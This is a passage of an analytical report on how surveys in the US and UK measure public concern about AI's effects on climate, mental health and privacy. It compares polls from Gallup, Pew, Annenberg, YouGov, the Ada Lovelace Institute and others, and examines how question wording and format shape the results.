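A longer series of polls also shows rising opposition. The news site Heatmap has asked registered voters the same question in the same words four times, and opposition to a data centre near their home rose from 42% in August 2025 to about 75% a year later, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

The level of opposition depends heavily on whether a survey offers a neutral answer. In March, Annenberg found 49% opposed, while Gallup (2026) found 71% in a telephone survey of 1,000 adults. Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer, which 30% chose, and Gallup did not. Among people who took a side, opposition was nearly the same, at 70% in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's.

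Gallup gives the best reasons to think that some of this is evidence of climate concern. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 78% of people who worry about the quality of the environment oppose a local data centre, compared with a smaller majority, 52%, of those who don't. In April, Gallup asked a separate web sample for their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy, and 16% mentioned pollution. But the pollution category includes noise, and Gallup doesn't mention climate change or carbon in its account of the answers.

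The effect of location is a stronger reason to doubt that opposition to data centres is mainly about climate. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so someone opposed purely on climate grounds should object to a data centre three states away as much as to one next door. But in a poll for the climate campaign America Is All In (2026), 43% supported and 34% opposed building data centres in the United States, while 35% supported and 44% opposed building them in their own community. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites a Heatmap poll in which Americans were more willing to accept a coal-fired power station nearby than an AI data centre, whereas people concerned mainly about emissions would prefer the data centre.

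In Annenberg's summer wave, 61% opposed a local data centre and 48% expected AI to harm the environment, so at least 13% of adults opposed the building without expecting that harm. Among people aged 65 and over, at least 22% did. These opponents may have been thinking of traffic, noise or the look of the place. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that, in a Harvard poll, expected effects on community life mattered more to people than power bills did.

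People may also oppose data centres as a way of objecting to AI. In an experiment at the University of Virginia, researchers compared attitudes to data centres, warehouses, nuclear power stations and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three on their own merits, but use data centres to express their opinion of the AI industry. E&E News describes a poll in which 30% of respondents aged 18 to 24 named job losses as a top concern about data centres, more than named electricity prices. This concern seems to be about AI's effects rather than the data centres' location.

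Annenberg's trend complicates this explanation. Opposition to local data centres jumped in four months while views of AI's impact on the country hardly changed, and in the summer heavy users of AI were about as opposed (60%) as non-users (64%). Both findings can be right, because dislike of AI may explain part of the opposition at any one time without explaining the rise. Either way, opposition to a nearby data centre is a poor substitute for a climate question in a concern index.

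### Climate attitudes and party

In the United States, worry about climate change differs sharply by party. If a survey question about AI and the environment measured only this older attitude, the answers would differ by party in the same way.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry a great deal about AI data centres' environmental impact (Gallup, March 2026) | 56% | 27% | 29 |
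| Expect AI to harm the environment (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Expect AI to be bad for household utility costs (Annenberg, spring 2026) | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Expect AI to do more to hurt than help the environment (AP-NORC, 2025) | 37% | 28% | 9 |

The political gap is generally wider on questions about the environment than on questions about bills or buildings. When Climate Power (2026) asked what was most concerning about data centres near people's homes, 62% of liberals and 67% of conservatives picked higher utility costs. AP-NORC found smaller gaps than the other surveys, perhaps because it asked before data centres had become such a prominent political subject.

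Gallup's March survey shows most clearly that worry about AI data centres overlaps with worry about global warming but isn't the same. It included AI data centres in a list of environmental problems, and 46% of adults said they personally worried about them a great deal, compared with 44% for global warming. Among Republicans, UPI (2026) reports, the figures were 27% for AI data centres and 6% for global warming. At least 21% of Republicans were therefore very worried about the data centres' environmental impact but not very worried about global warming. Concern about water or farmland, or dislike of technology companies, could explain this.

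Concern about AI's environmental impact rose 12 points in one year, but growing worry about the climate is unlikely to be the reason. Gallup has found worry about global warming between 39% and 46% throughout the past decade. In what appears to be a separate poll, AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who believe climate change is happening fell from 73% to 66% in a year.

A climate item is more reliable for tracking change over time than for comparing groups. In an index of the four harms, Democrats would score higher on climate partly because of views they held before they had heard of chatbots. Researchers could allow for this by also asking about climate change in general, or by using AP-NORC's other three industries as a baseline. Suppose that Priya and Marcus, the invented teacher and retired firefighter, both rate their concern about AI's environmental impact at 4 out of 5. Priya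 also gives 4 to cryptocurrency, meat and air travel, while Marcus gives each of them 1. Subtracting the average of the other three ratings leaves Priya with 0 and Marcus with 3. The adjusted score isolates concern specific to AI, but it makes Priya look unconcerned when she is worried about all four industries, so researchers should report it alongside the original rating.

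## Mental health: concern about society and concern about a chatbot

In the UK tracker's summer 2024 wave, 10% of respondents chose harm to mental health as one of AI's greatest risks. A few months later, another UK survey found that 63% of adults were concerned about mental health chatbots. Tracker respondents could choose up to three risks to society from a list of eleven. The second survey's question covered only mental health chatbots, which people can distrust without expecting AI to damage the nation's mental health.

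### Eight uses of AI, rated for benefit and for concern

The second survey was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for the same subjects. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (March 2025), the research organisation NatCen invited 5,650 members of its randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024, and 3,513 (62%) took part. Unlike the tracker, the survey therefore used a probability sample. The institutes included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

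The survey covered eight uses of AI. The institutes described a mental health chatbot as a tool, usually from a private company and sometimes for a fee, that responds to the emotions people express and offers support or advice. Respondents rated how beneficial they thought it would be and, separately, how concerned they were about it. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) gives the answers as "very", "fairly", "not very" and "not at all". Subtracting each person's concern score from their benefit score gives a net benefit between −3 and +3. Someone who finds a chatbot fairly beneficial but is very concerned about it scores −1.

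| Use of AI | Beneficial | Concerned | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 1.17 |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% | 0.38 |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | −0.07 |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | −0.56 |

The same people liked general-purpose chatbots and disliked mental health ones, although the two kinds overlap. According to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of people who had used a chatbot for mental health support used a general-purpose one and 29% a dedicated one. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that respondents may not have known how closely the two kinds are related.

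Only 25% had heard of mental health chatbots before the survey, so most respondents were reacting to a description they had just read. Seven percent had used one. The report puts that at about two million people, based on a UK population of 68.3 million, but 7% of that population is 4.8 million, and 7% of adults alone is nearly four million.

### Faster help, and the fear of isolation

Respondents also ticked specific benefits and concerns from two lists, with no limit on the number.

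| Possible benefit | Chose it | Possible concern | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster way to get support | 50% | Isolation, by replacing human contact | 68% |
| Useful for certain groups, such as people with mobility conditions | 46% | Unclear that users are not talking to a human | 63% |
| Feels human, which helps prevent isolation | 33% | Misleading and potentially harmful advice | 62% |
| Saves money on staff | 28% | Users rely on it too heavily | 57% |
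| Discriminates less than professionals | 27% | Less accurate in suggesting treatment | 49% |
| Suggests treatment more accurately than professionals | 7% | Hard to know who is responsible for mistakes | 46% |
| | | Hard to understand its decisions | 44% |
| | | Job cuts | 41% |
| | | Less secure personal data | 39% |
| | | Unreliable, so help is delayed | 37% |
| | | Discrimination against certain groups | 12% |

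Half of adults saw faster support as a benefit, but only 36% rated the chatbots as beneficial, so at least 14% saw the advantage but didn't think it made the chatbots worthwhile. For example, a man who has waited months for a therapist might value faster support but still think that quick bad advice is worse than none.

On average, people ticked 5.2 concerns and 1.9 benefits. The list of concerns is nearly twice as long, which explains part of the difference. But people also ticked a larger share of the concerns (47%) than of the benefits (32%).

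Some of the concern about these chatbots has little to do with mental health. Sixty-eight percent of people with left-wing views were concerned about them, compared with 59% of those with right-wing views, although almost equal shares saw a benefit (36% and 35%). Of the specific worries that Sippy and colleagues compare, the two groups differed most on job losses (47% and 32%). In a YouGov poll of Americans about AI mental health tools, 49% worried about data privacy and 50% about harmful advice.

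The list for general-purpose chatbots has no mental health item, but it includes harm to the environment from energy use, which 26% ticked. Only 9% had chosen a similar option that summer on the tracker's list, which allowed up to three choices. The figures for jobs were much closer, at 42% and 38%. One question is about chatbots and the other about AI as a whole, so they are not directly equivalent. Still, this is the pattern to expect if a limit on choices mainly lowers the figures for harms that people take seriously but rarely rank first.

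### Rising concern about the other uses

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute added mental health chatbots to their survey in 2024, so there is no trend yet. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports the first wave, in which 4,010 adults in Great Britain each answered questions about nine of 17 uses of AI. Fieldwork began in November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. That wave included healthcare chatbots in general, which people found about as beneficial as concerning.

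Six other uses of AI appeared in both waves. The share of people who saw a benefit changed little, but concern rose, most sharply for assessing welfare eligibility (from 44% to 59%). Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) says that concern rose for all six uses, while NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* says that it rose for all except driverless cars.

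Concern about driverless cars rose from 72% to 75%. Only about half of the first sample answered that question, so the margin of error on the change is about 2.4 points before weighting. A design effect of 1.5 would raise the margin to about 3 points, which would make the rise only borderline statistically significant.

The two waves also used different panels, and only the second included Northern Ireland. The middle answers appear as "somewhat" in the first report and "fairly" in the second. These differences could account for a change of a few points, but probably not the 15-point rise on welfare.

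### A battery about technology, not AI

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) covers all four harms in a battery of 25 items. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, 2,177 US adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel rated their concern about effects on each. Eighty-three percent were very or somewhat concerned about personal privacy, 73% about mental health, 62% about the job market and 58% about the environment.

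The survey question is about "the effects of technology" and doesn't mention AI, which makes it less suitable for a concern index. Many respondents probably had social media in mind when they answered about mental health. In the same survey, 53% said that social media had had a negative effect on society, compared with 44% for AI.

Even an index of concern about technology would have a small sample. Each person saw a random 15 of the 25 items, so the chance of seeing all four harms was

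$$\frac{15 \times 14 \times 13 \times 12}{25 \times 24 \times 23 \times 22} \approx 0.11$$

or about 235 people.

Respondents were less negative about their own lives. Twenty-six percent said that technology had a negative effect on their mental health, 27% said it had a positive one and 42% said neither. The gap between this 26% and the 73% resembles the gap between answers about the country's jobs and answers about people's own jobs. Again the questions differ, since the 26% reported an effect and the 73% expressed concern.

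Another YouGov question does name AI. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that 43% of Americans were very concerned about this possibility in spring 2026, up from 35% in June 2025. The wording is narrower than "mental health" because it covers only existing problems that AI might make worse.

Among adults under 30, the share who were very concerned rose from 29% to 45%. The share who would be comfortable with an AI therapist also rose, from 23% in August 2025 to 37%. Both changes may be real, since someone can want the help and still worry about its effect on others. But this is an opt-in sample, and bogus respondents could have pushed up both figures.

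### Treatment, companion, children or general unease

*Mental health* can refer to several things in a survey about AI, and pollsters get different answers depending on which they name.

Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,519 US adults from September 2025. Sixty-seven percent were at least somewhat concerned about humans developing relationships with AI, compared with 86% for misinformation and 82% for job loss. The answer scale makes all these figures high. For misinformation, the published options are "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all" concerned, plus one for people unfamiliar with the topic. If Verasight used the same options for every topic, someone who was slightly worried about relationships with AI had to choose between "somewhat", which counts towards the 67%, and "not at all".

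| What "mental health" might mean | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment | Comfort with an AI therapist (YouGov, spring 2026) | 66% uncomfortable |
| A companion | Humans developing relationships with AI (Verasight, 2025) | 67% at least somewhat concerned |
| Effects on children | Technology's effect on children's development (YouGov, early 2026) | 79% very or somewhat concerned |
| General unease | "I feel anxious about the rise of AI" (Verasight, 2025) | 50% agree |

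Priya, the invented trainee teacher, could give a different answer to each. She might be happy to try an AI therapist, see no harm in a widower's chatbot companion, worry a great deal about her pupils and feel no anxiety herself. If a pollster asked her about "mental health and well-being", as in the Annenberg survey, she would have to decide which of these the pollster meant.

Estimates of how many people use AI for their mental health also depend on what counts as such use. Ipsos (2025) asked 2,189 British adults aged 16 to 75 what they had ever used AI for. Nine percent had used it as they would a therapist or counsellor, 11% as a companion and 18% for advice about personal problems. In the United States, a RAND Corporation study found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots when "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", up from 13.1% a year earlier. The Washington Times (2026)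 calls this mental health advice, but a teenager who turns to a chatbot when angry with a friend may not consider it that.

Survey researchers normally check how people understand a term like "mental health" through cognitive interviews, in which people answer a question and then explain what they took it to mean. No pollster appears to have published such interviews on the term's use in questions about AI. The closest evidence comes from open interviews that YouGov conducted using an AI interviewer. Mental health came up in the same group of conversations as companionship, face-to-face contact and overreliance on AI. One man described using Google's Gemini "as a kind of therapy" after his wife's death. But AI wrote the description of that group, and the interviews don't show how the same people would have understood "mental health" in a one-line survey question.

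To learn more about whom respondents have in mind, a pollster could randomly give a third of them the bare item, a third an item about people who use chatbots for therapy, and a third an item about children who confide in chatbots. If the bare item and the item about children gave nearly the same result, and the therapy item gave a different one, respondents to the bare item would probably be thinking mostly of children. Asking them afterwards whom they had in mind would strengthen that conclusion.

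### Loneliness, depression and stress

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with three specific problems (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

| Problem | Help | Hurt | Net score (help minus hurt) | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | −20 | 14% | 27% |
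| Depression | 17% | 36% | −19 | 14% | 33% |
| Stress | 22% | 29% | −7 | 18% | 31% |

The net score varies with the problem, from −20 for loneliness to −7 for stress. Both are plausible problems to ask about. *From Chatbots to Confidants*, a 2026 study across several countries, collected 731 real requests for emotional support and found that both were among the main reasons for them.

Kikuchi and colleagues describe younger adults as largely pessimistic, but much of the age gap comes from older people who aren't sure. On depression, 41% of adults under 30 and 32% of those aged 65 and over said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help. When people who weren't sure are excluded (20% of the younger group and 46% of the older), the figures are about 51% and 59%. The older group is then more negative, though the eight-point gap could be due to chance. On loneliness, the younger group remains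 more negative after the same exclusion, but the gap shrinks from 17 points to about four.

Pew's question is about the people who use chatbots for support, so it doesn't measure expected harm to society. Someone may think chatbots are bad for lonely people but that too few lonely people use them to affect the country's mental health. In a February 2026 survey, one in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

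Other questions are about relationships in society as a whole. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of US adults think AI will weaken bonds between people a lot or somewhat. In Pew's 2025 survey (Kennedy and colleagues), 50% expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected AI to improve it. Loneliness can damage mental health, but people may regret losing human contact without considering it a health problem.

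Some surveys include only people who already use AI for emotional or social purposes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), for example, surveyed 1,000 such adults in the US. Their answers are useful for studying users but can't show what the public thinks of AI companions.

### Anxiety about AI

Concern about AI's effect on mental health is a judgement about other people's health, whereas anxiety about AI is the respondent's own emotional state, which AI anxiety scales are meant to measure. A psychiatrist may be very concerned that chatbots harm her patients and still feel calm about AI. Marcus, the invented retired firefighter who loses sleep over AI escaping human control, may never have thought about its effect on anyone's mental health.

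Reports sometimes mix people's emotions about AI with their concerns or expectations about it. Verasight presents the 50% who "feel anxious about the rise of AI" as an emotional measure consistent with its concern items, and discusses worry about relationships with AI under the same heading. Rainie and Anderson call Americans "deeply anxious" about AI's effect on what it means to be human, but their main findings come from questions about people's expectations and confidence. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* comes closer to measuring emotion, because respondents chose words for their own feelings. Baby boomers were more likely than younger generations to choose "angry" and "nervous".

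Anxiety about AI could itself become a mental health problem if it kept enough people awake. An agree/disagree item can't show that this has happened, because "anxious" covers everything from mild unease to panic. A pollster would have to ask how often worry disturbs people's sleep or work, and whether AI is the cause.

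## Privacy: open questions, lists and ratings compared

Privacy can look like a minor worry about AI or the biggest one, depending partly on how pollsters let people answer. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) asked 330 Americans to write down their fears about AI, and 17 mentioned privacy while 144 mentioned jobs. In the UK tracker, about a quarter of respondents chose privacy from a list. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans to rate each area separately, 69% expected harm to privacy.

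| Survey | How people answered | Privacy | Jobs | Privacy's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreira and colleagues, US, published 2025 | Wrote down their fears | 5% | 44% | Joint 10th of 12 |
| UK tracker, 2024 | Chose up to three risks | 24% | 38% | 5th of 11 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, US, summer 2026 | Rated each area | 69% | 58% | 1st of 13 |

These surveys differ in more than format. They cover two countries and at least two years. The first two used opt-in samples, and the third used a probability sample. The UK privacy option was narrower than Annenberg's.

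Annenberg's respondents judged whether AI's effect would be good or bad, not how much it mattered. Only 6% expected AI to be good for privacy, perhaps because it is hard to think of ways it could be. A person can be sure that AI will erode privacy and still worry much less about that than about unemployment. Privacy can therefore rank first for expected harm but tenth among people's fears.

Still, question format alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose 100 people all expect AI to harm jobs, truth in the news, human control and privacy, but all worry slightly less about privacy than the other three. None of them would mention privacy if asked to write down their two main fears, or choose it if asked to pick three risks from a list. But if asked to rate all four, 100% would say they expect harm to privacy.

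### What people write when nobody prompts them

Moreira and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first described AI as they would to a friend. They then rated their fear and their hope from 0 to 10 and wrote a short text about each. The researchers sorted the texts into themes and kept the themes that included at least ten participants.

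Neither climate nor mental health became a theme. The closest theme to mental health was reduced social connectedness, with 11 mentions. Some participants wrote about AI's energy use, but the researchers put those answers under "irresponsible use of AI", which had 66 mentions. More than ten people may therefore have mentioned the environment.

The same decision lowered the figure for privacy, because "irresponsible use" also includes unauthorised surveillance. If 22 of the 66 mentions were about surveillance and the researchers had counted them as privacy, privacy would have had 39 mentions instead of 17 and ranked sixth instead of joint tenth.

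Open questions therefore don't remove the researcher's influence, since someone still has to draw up the categories. Moreira and colleagues say they derived theirs from the answers, but nine of their twelve fears have almost the same names as items in an earlier rating question. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus Theory* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) analyses that question, in which 2,105 US adults rated their concern about 18 possible consequences of AI in September 2021. Neither list includes climate or mental health. If Moreira and colleagues borrowed labels from the earlier list, they may have been less likely to create a category for either subject.

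The wording of an open question also affects the answers. In 2025, the polling firm Civiqs asked Americans, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that 7% mainly mentioned privacy and data security, 9% jobs and 2% the environment. The privacy figure is close to Moreira and colleagues' 5%, but the jobs figure is far below their 44%. "Unsafe" suggests errors and misuse, and few people would call job loss a safety problem.

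Civiqs also counted each person only under the theme they expressed most strongly. Someone who wrote two sentences about layoffs and one about stolen data would count only towards jobs. Civiqs had a separate category for deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud (8%), some of which other researchers might have counted as privacy.

### Recall and competition

An open question requires people to think of a risk themselves, not just recognise one on a list. The risks they think of depend on what "AI" brings to mind. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI they thought of. Twenty-nine percent named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. None of the categories was about surveillance cameras or online tracking. Chatbots also raise privacy questions, but someone who pictures one writing an essay may think first of writers losing their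 jobs.

People also gave fewer answers to the open question than to the UK list. In Moreira and colleagues' study, participants mentioned the twelve fears 493 times, or about 1.5 mentions per person, compared with 2.4 choices per person in the tracker. This explains only part of the gap, because privacy also made up a smaller share of the answers, at about 3% of the mentions compared with 10% of the choices. The rest could come from people recognising a risk they hadn't thought of, and from differences in country, wording and coding.

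People might raise more concerns if it were easier to answer at length. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 US adults spoke their answers into a microphone. Someone who speaks for a minute has more chances to mention privacy than someone who types a line, although the speaker may still mention jobs first.

Lists have the opposite weakness, since people rarely add a risk that isn't listed. Researchers usually decide what to include without consulting respondents. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers based on public surveys about AI and found that 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage.

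Respondents may also have to leave out some concerns when a list limits the number of choices, as in the UK tracker. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) asked American voters to pick their most important issue from a list of 16, then their second most important. One percent put AI first, and 4% put it first or second. These figures, like the tracker's percentages, don't show how many people are worried about AI.

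### The order of questions and the habit of agreeing

Pew's experiments with opt-in samples have shown that an answer's position on a list can change how many people choose it, so pollsters vary the order. When Pew asked in February 2026 whether AI would make people's personal information more or less secure, some respondents saw "more secure" first and others saw "less secure" first. Seventy-one percent chose "less secure", 3% chose "more secure", 10% expected little difference and 16% were not sure.

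Question order is harder to deal with. An open question that follows a list of risks will partly measure how well people remember the list. If the open question comes first, it may influence the ratings that follow, because people have just committed to a view in writing.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both statements. They may have been right, since AI could easily have both kinds of outcome, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern.

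One comparison suggests that this habit has little effect on the figures for jobs. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for the campaign group Tech Oversight in December 2025, 69% of 1,800 registered voters agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities". Three months later, Quinnipiac asked adults to choose between a decrease, an increase and little difference, and 70% expected a decrease. If many people were just agreeing with the statement in the first poll, its figure should have been clearly higher.

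People's habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the high figures for privacy in the Pew and Annenberg surveys either. Both pollsters offered positive and negative answers, so respondents had no statement to agree with.

### Experiments that change only the format

To isolate the effect of format, researchers have to give different versions of a question to randomly assigned groups from one sample. Nobody appears to have done this for privacy and AI, but researchers have run such experiments on other subjects.

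After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. One group answered in their own words, and the other chose from a list of five issues but could give a different answer. In the first group, 35% named the economy and 43% named something that wasn't among the five issues. In the group that saw the list, 58% chose the economy and 8% named something else. Seeing the list made people more likely to choose one of its issues.

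*Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* (2022) describes an experiment on self-driving vehicles, a use of AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three questionnaires about commuting in them. The first measured attitudes with five-point agreement scales, the second with open questions, and the third with the same scales after two open questions. The researchers included the third because their earlier work had found that open questions change people's answers to the scales that follow.

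The researchers dropped people whose open answers had fewer than seven words, because they wanted full sentences. Rules like this can distort a measure of privacy concern, since a clear answer such as "Hackers stealing my data" has only four words. Moreira and colleagues required at least 70 characters, which may favour fears that people can describe at length, such as a chain of events leading from layoffs to poverty.

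Moreira and colleagues also showed the same 330 people ten pairs of statements, drawn from 20 hopes and 20 fears of prominent people in AI, and asked which statement in each pair they wished society had spent money on. The researchers report as a main finding that the public fears AI getting out of control. This finding presumably comes from the pairs, because the answers to the open question included 49 mentions of loss of control and 144 of jobs.

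Format may not be the only cause of the difference. Before choosing between the pairs, participants had to read the views of at least five of the prominent people, some of whom may have warned about loss of control. People may also fear a problem such as job losses without wanting to spend money on it, because they doubt that money would prevent it.

A pollster could test how question format affects measured concern about privacy by randomly dividing one sample into three groups. One group would write down AI's main risks, another would choose three from a list, and the third would rate every risk on that list. With the same wording, month and population, any difference between the groups larger than chance would explain would come from the format.

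### The Rutgers monitor

Ratings of privacy also vary from survey to survey. The Rutgers University-led National AI Opinion Monitor began in late 2024. In its first wave, 41% of Americans said AI does more harm than good in protecting personal information, according to Rutgers' *Survey Reveals Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI's Rising Influence*. This share is about 30 points below the Pew and Annenberg figures from 2026.

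Opinion may have worsened between the surveys, but the wording is at least as likely an explanation. "Protecting personal information" could make people think of software that blocks hackers, a use of AI that most would welcome. The Rutgers question is also about what AI does now, while Annenberg's is about the next ten years.

Even within Pew's panel, answers depend on what kind of information the question is about. Seventy-one percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure, but when Pew asked in June 2026 about the security of patients' health information, only about half expected AI to worsen it. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls*, note that many people were unsure about AI's effects on healthcare. Others may trust a hospital with their records more than they trust a technology company.

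The Rutgers team planned three surveys a year but has completed three in total.

| Wave | Fieldwork | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 October to 8 November 2024 | 4,767 |
| 2 | 30 July to 18 August 2025 | 5,139 |
| 3 | 5 July to 1 August 2026 | 5,154 |

The latest wave used an opt-in sample from the survey marketplace PureSpectrum, with quotas and weights to match the population. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the 2026 results but gives no new figure for personal information, so for now the 41% is a single reading and can't show a trend.

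The monitor does track other attitudes. Half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in 2026, and the share who said they were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Few other AI survey questions ask people to name their own emotions. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest hardly changed overall, at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

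Rutgers first reported that 53% had used a generative AI service in late 2024, but the 2026 announcement gives 50% for the same survey. The definition has probably changed, since the 50% covers "at least one major AI tool". The 50% is therefore the better baseline for measuring the rise to 72% in 2026.

The Rutgers sample may include some careless respondents. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48% on average, about what random guessing would give if there were only two answers. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. This could reflect overconfidence, or people who click at random and claim to use everything. But false claims of heavy use are probably not very common, because 27% of the Rutgers sample said they used AI every day, close to the 24% in Pew's probability sample who used chatbots at least daily.

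### Three harms in one statement

The health research group Research!America asks Americans which of two statements is closer to their view. One is that AI has "tremendous potential to bring about advancements that will improve my life". The other is that AI "presents significant risks to my quality of life" because it could cost people their jobs, erode their privacy or lead to the misuse of their data.

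The share choosing the second statement rose from about 33% to 49%, and the share choosing the first fell from about 52% to 43%, according to Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026). Some of the rise occurred because fewer people were unsure. Among those who chose a statement, the second statement's share still rose, from about 39% to 53%.

Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled if it asks about two things but allows only one answer. This statement covers three. Helen, the invented payroll clerk, might choose it because software could take over her work, and a neighbour might choose it because a company sold his medical history. Their answers would look identical in the data. The share of Americans who chose the statement because of privacy could be from zero to 49%, and it could have fallen while the total rose.

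A concern index also combines several harms in one number, but researchers still have the separate answers and can check which harm changed. The Research!America question doesn't produce separate answers, so to tell the harms apart, the group would have to ask about each one on its own, or leave one out of the statement for randomly chosen respondents and see how far the figure falls.

Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also expects to lose their job to it agrees with both statements but has to pick one. The choice is also lopsided because the second statement lists specific harms, while the first mentions only "advancements". This may make the risks easier to picture.

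Research!America's explanation of the results goes beyond what the question can support. Sixty percent of people aged 18 to 24 chose the statement about risks. Research!America links this partly to young people's worries about climate change and the energy and water that data centres use, but the statement doesn't mention the environment. It also attributes the rise in concern to people learning more about AI, which the question doesn't measure.

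Even the start of the trend is unclear. One of the group's charts dates the first survey to the third quarter of 2020, while the source note on another lists August 2023. The difference matters because Pew found that concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023. If the first survey took place in 2020, the Research!America trend includes that jump. If it took place in August 2023, most of the increase came later, when Pew's figures were flat.

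### Do people who worry about privacy act differently?

Researchers have long noticed that people who say they care about privacy often give their data away, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. Pew's February 2026 survey shows that many chatbot users have privacy concerns about AI. Seventy-one percent of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 49% used chatbots, so at least 20% of adults, or about two-fifths of chatbot users, must have done both.

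Many users also ask chatbots about sensitive matters. Forty-two percent had used one for medical advice and 20% for emotional support or advice. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) also describes widespread concern alongside regular use, including for questions about health and household budgets.

People who don't use chatbots often give privacy as a reason. In the Pew survey, 54% of non-users called concern about how their personal information will be used a major reason, and 24% called it a minor one. Only lack of interest was a more common major reason, at 60%. At face value, this is good evidence that worry about privacy keeps many people from using chatbots.

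But the format probably makes privacy look more decisive than it is. Non-users rated each reason separately, so someone who has never wanted a chatbot may call privacy a major reason as well as lack of interest. Pew had also asked everyone about the security of their personal information earlier in the questionnaire, which may have made them think of privacy. Asking non-users an open question about why they don't use chatbots would probably give a much lower figure for privacy.

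Users also weren't asked about reasons, so their answers can't be compared with those of non-users. If 54% of users were just as concerned about their personal information, the concern wouldn't explain why one group uses chatbots and the other doesn't. Other surveys found little difference between users and non-users. In the Annenberg survey, nearly equal shares of heavy users and non-users expected harm to privacy. In the UK tracker, people who chose privacy as a top risk used AI only slightly less than average.

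General worry about AI also differs little between daily users and other adults. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried. Since half of all adults were worried and 27% used AI daily, the figure for other adults must be about 51%.

Worry about privacy may affect what people tell a chatbot more than whether they use one. Helen pasted a medical letter into a chatbot and regretted it. She might now remove her name before pasting a letter, or turn off the setting that lets the company train on her conversations. A survey would still record her as a user. To find out whether concern predicts such precautions, researchers could ask people to rate their concern and, with permission, check their privacy settings several months later.
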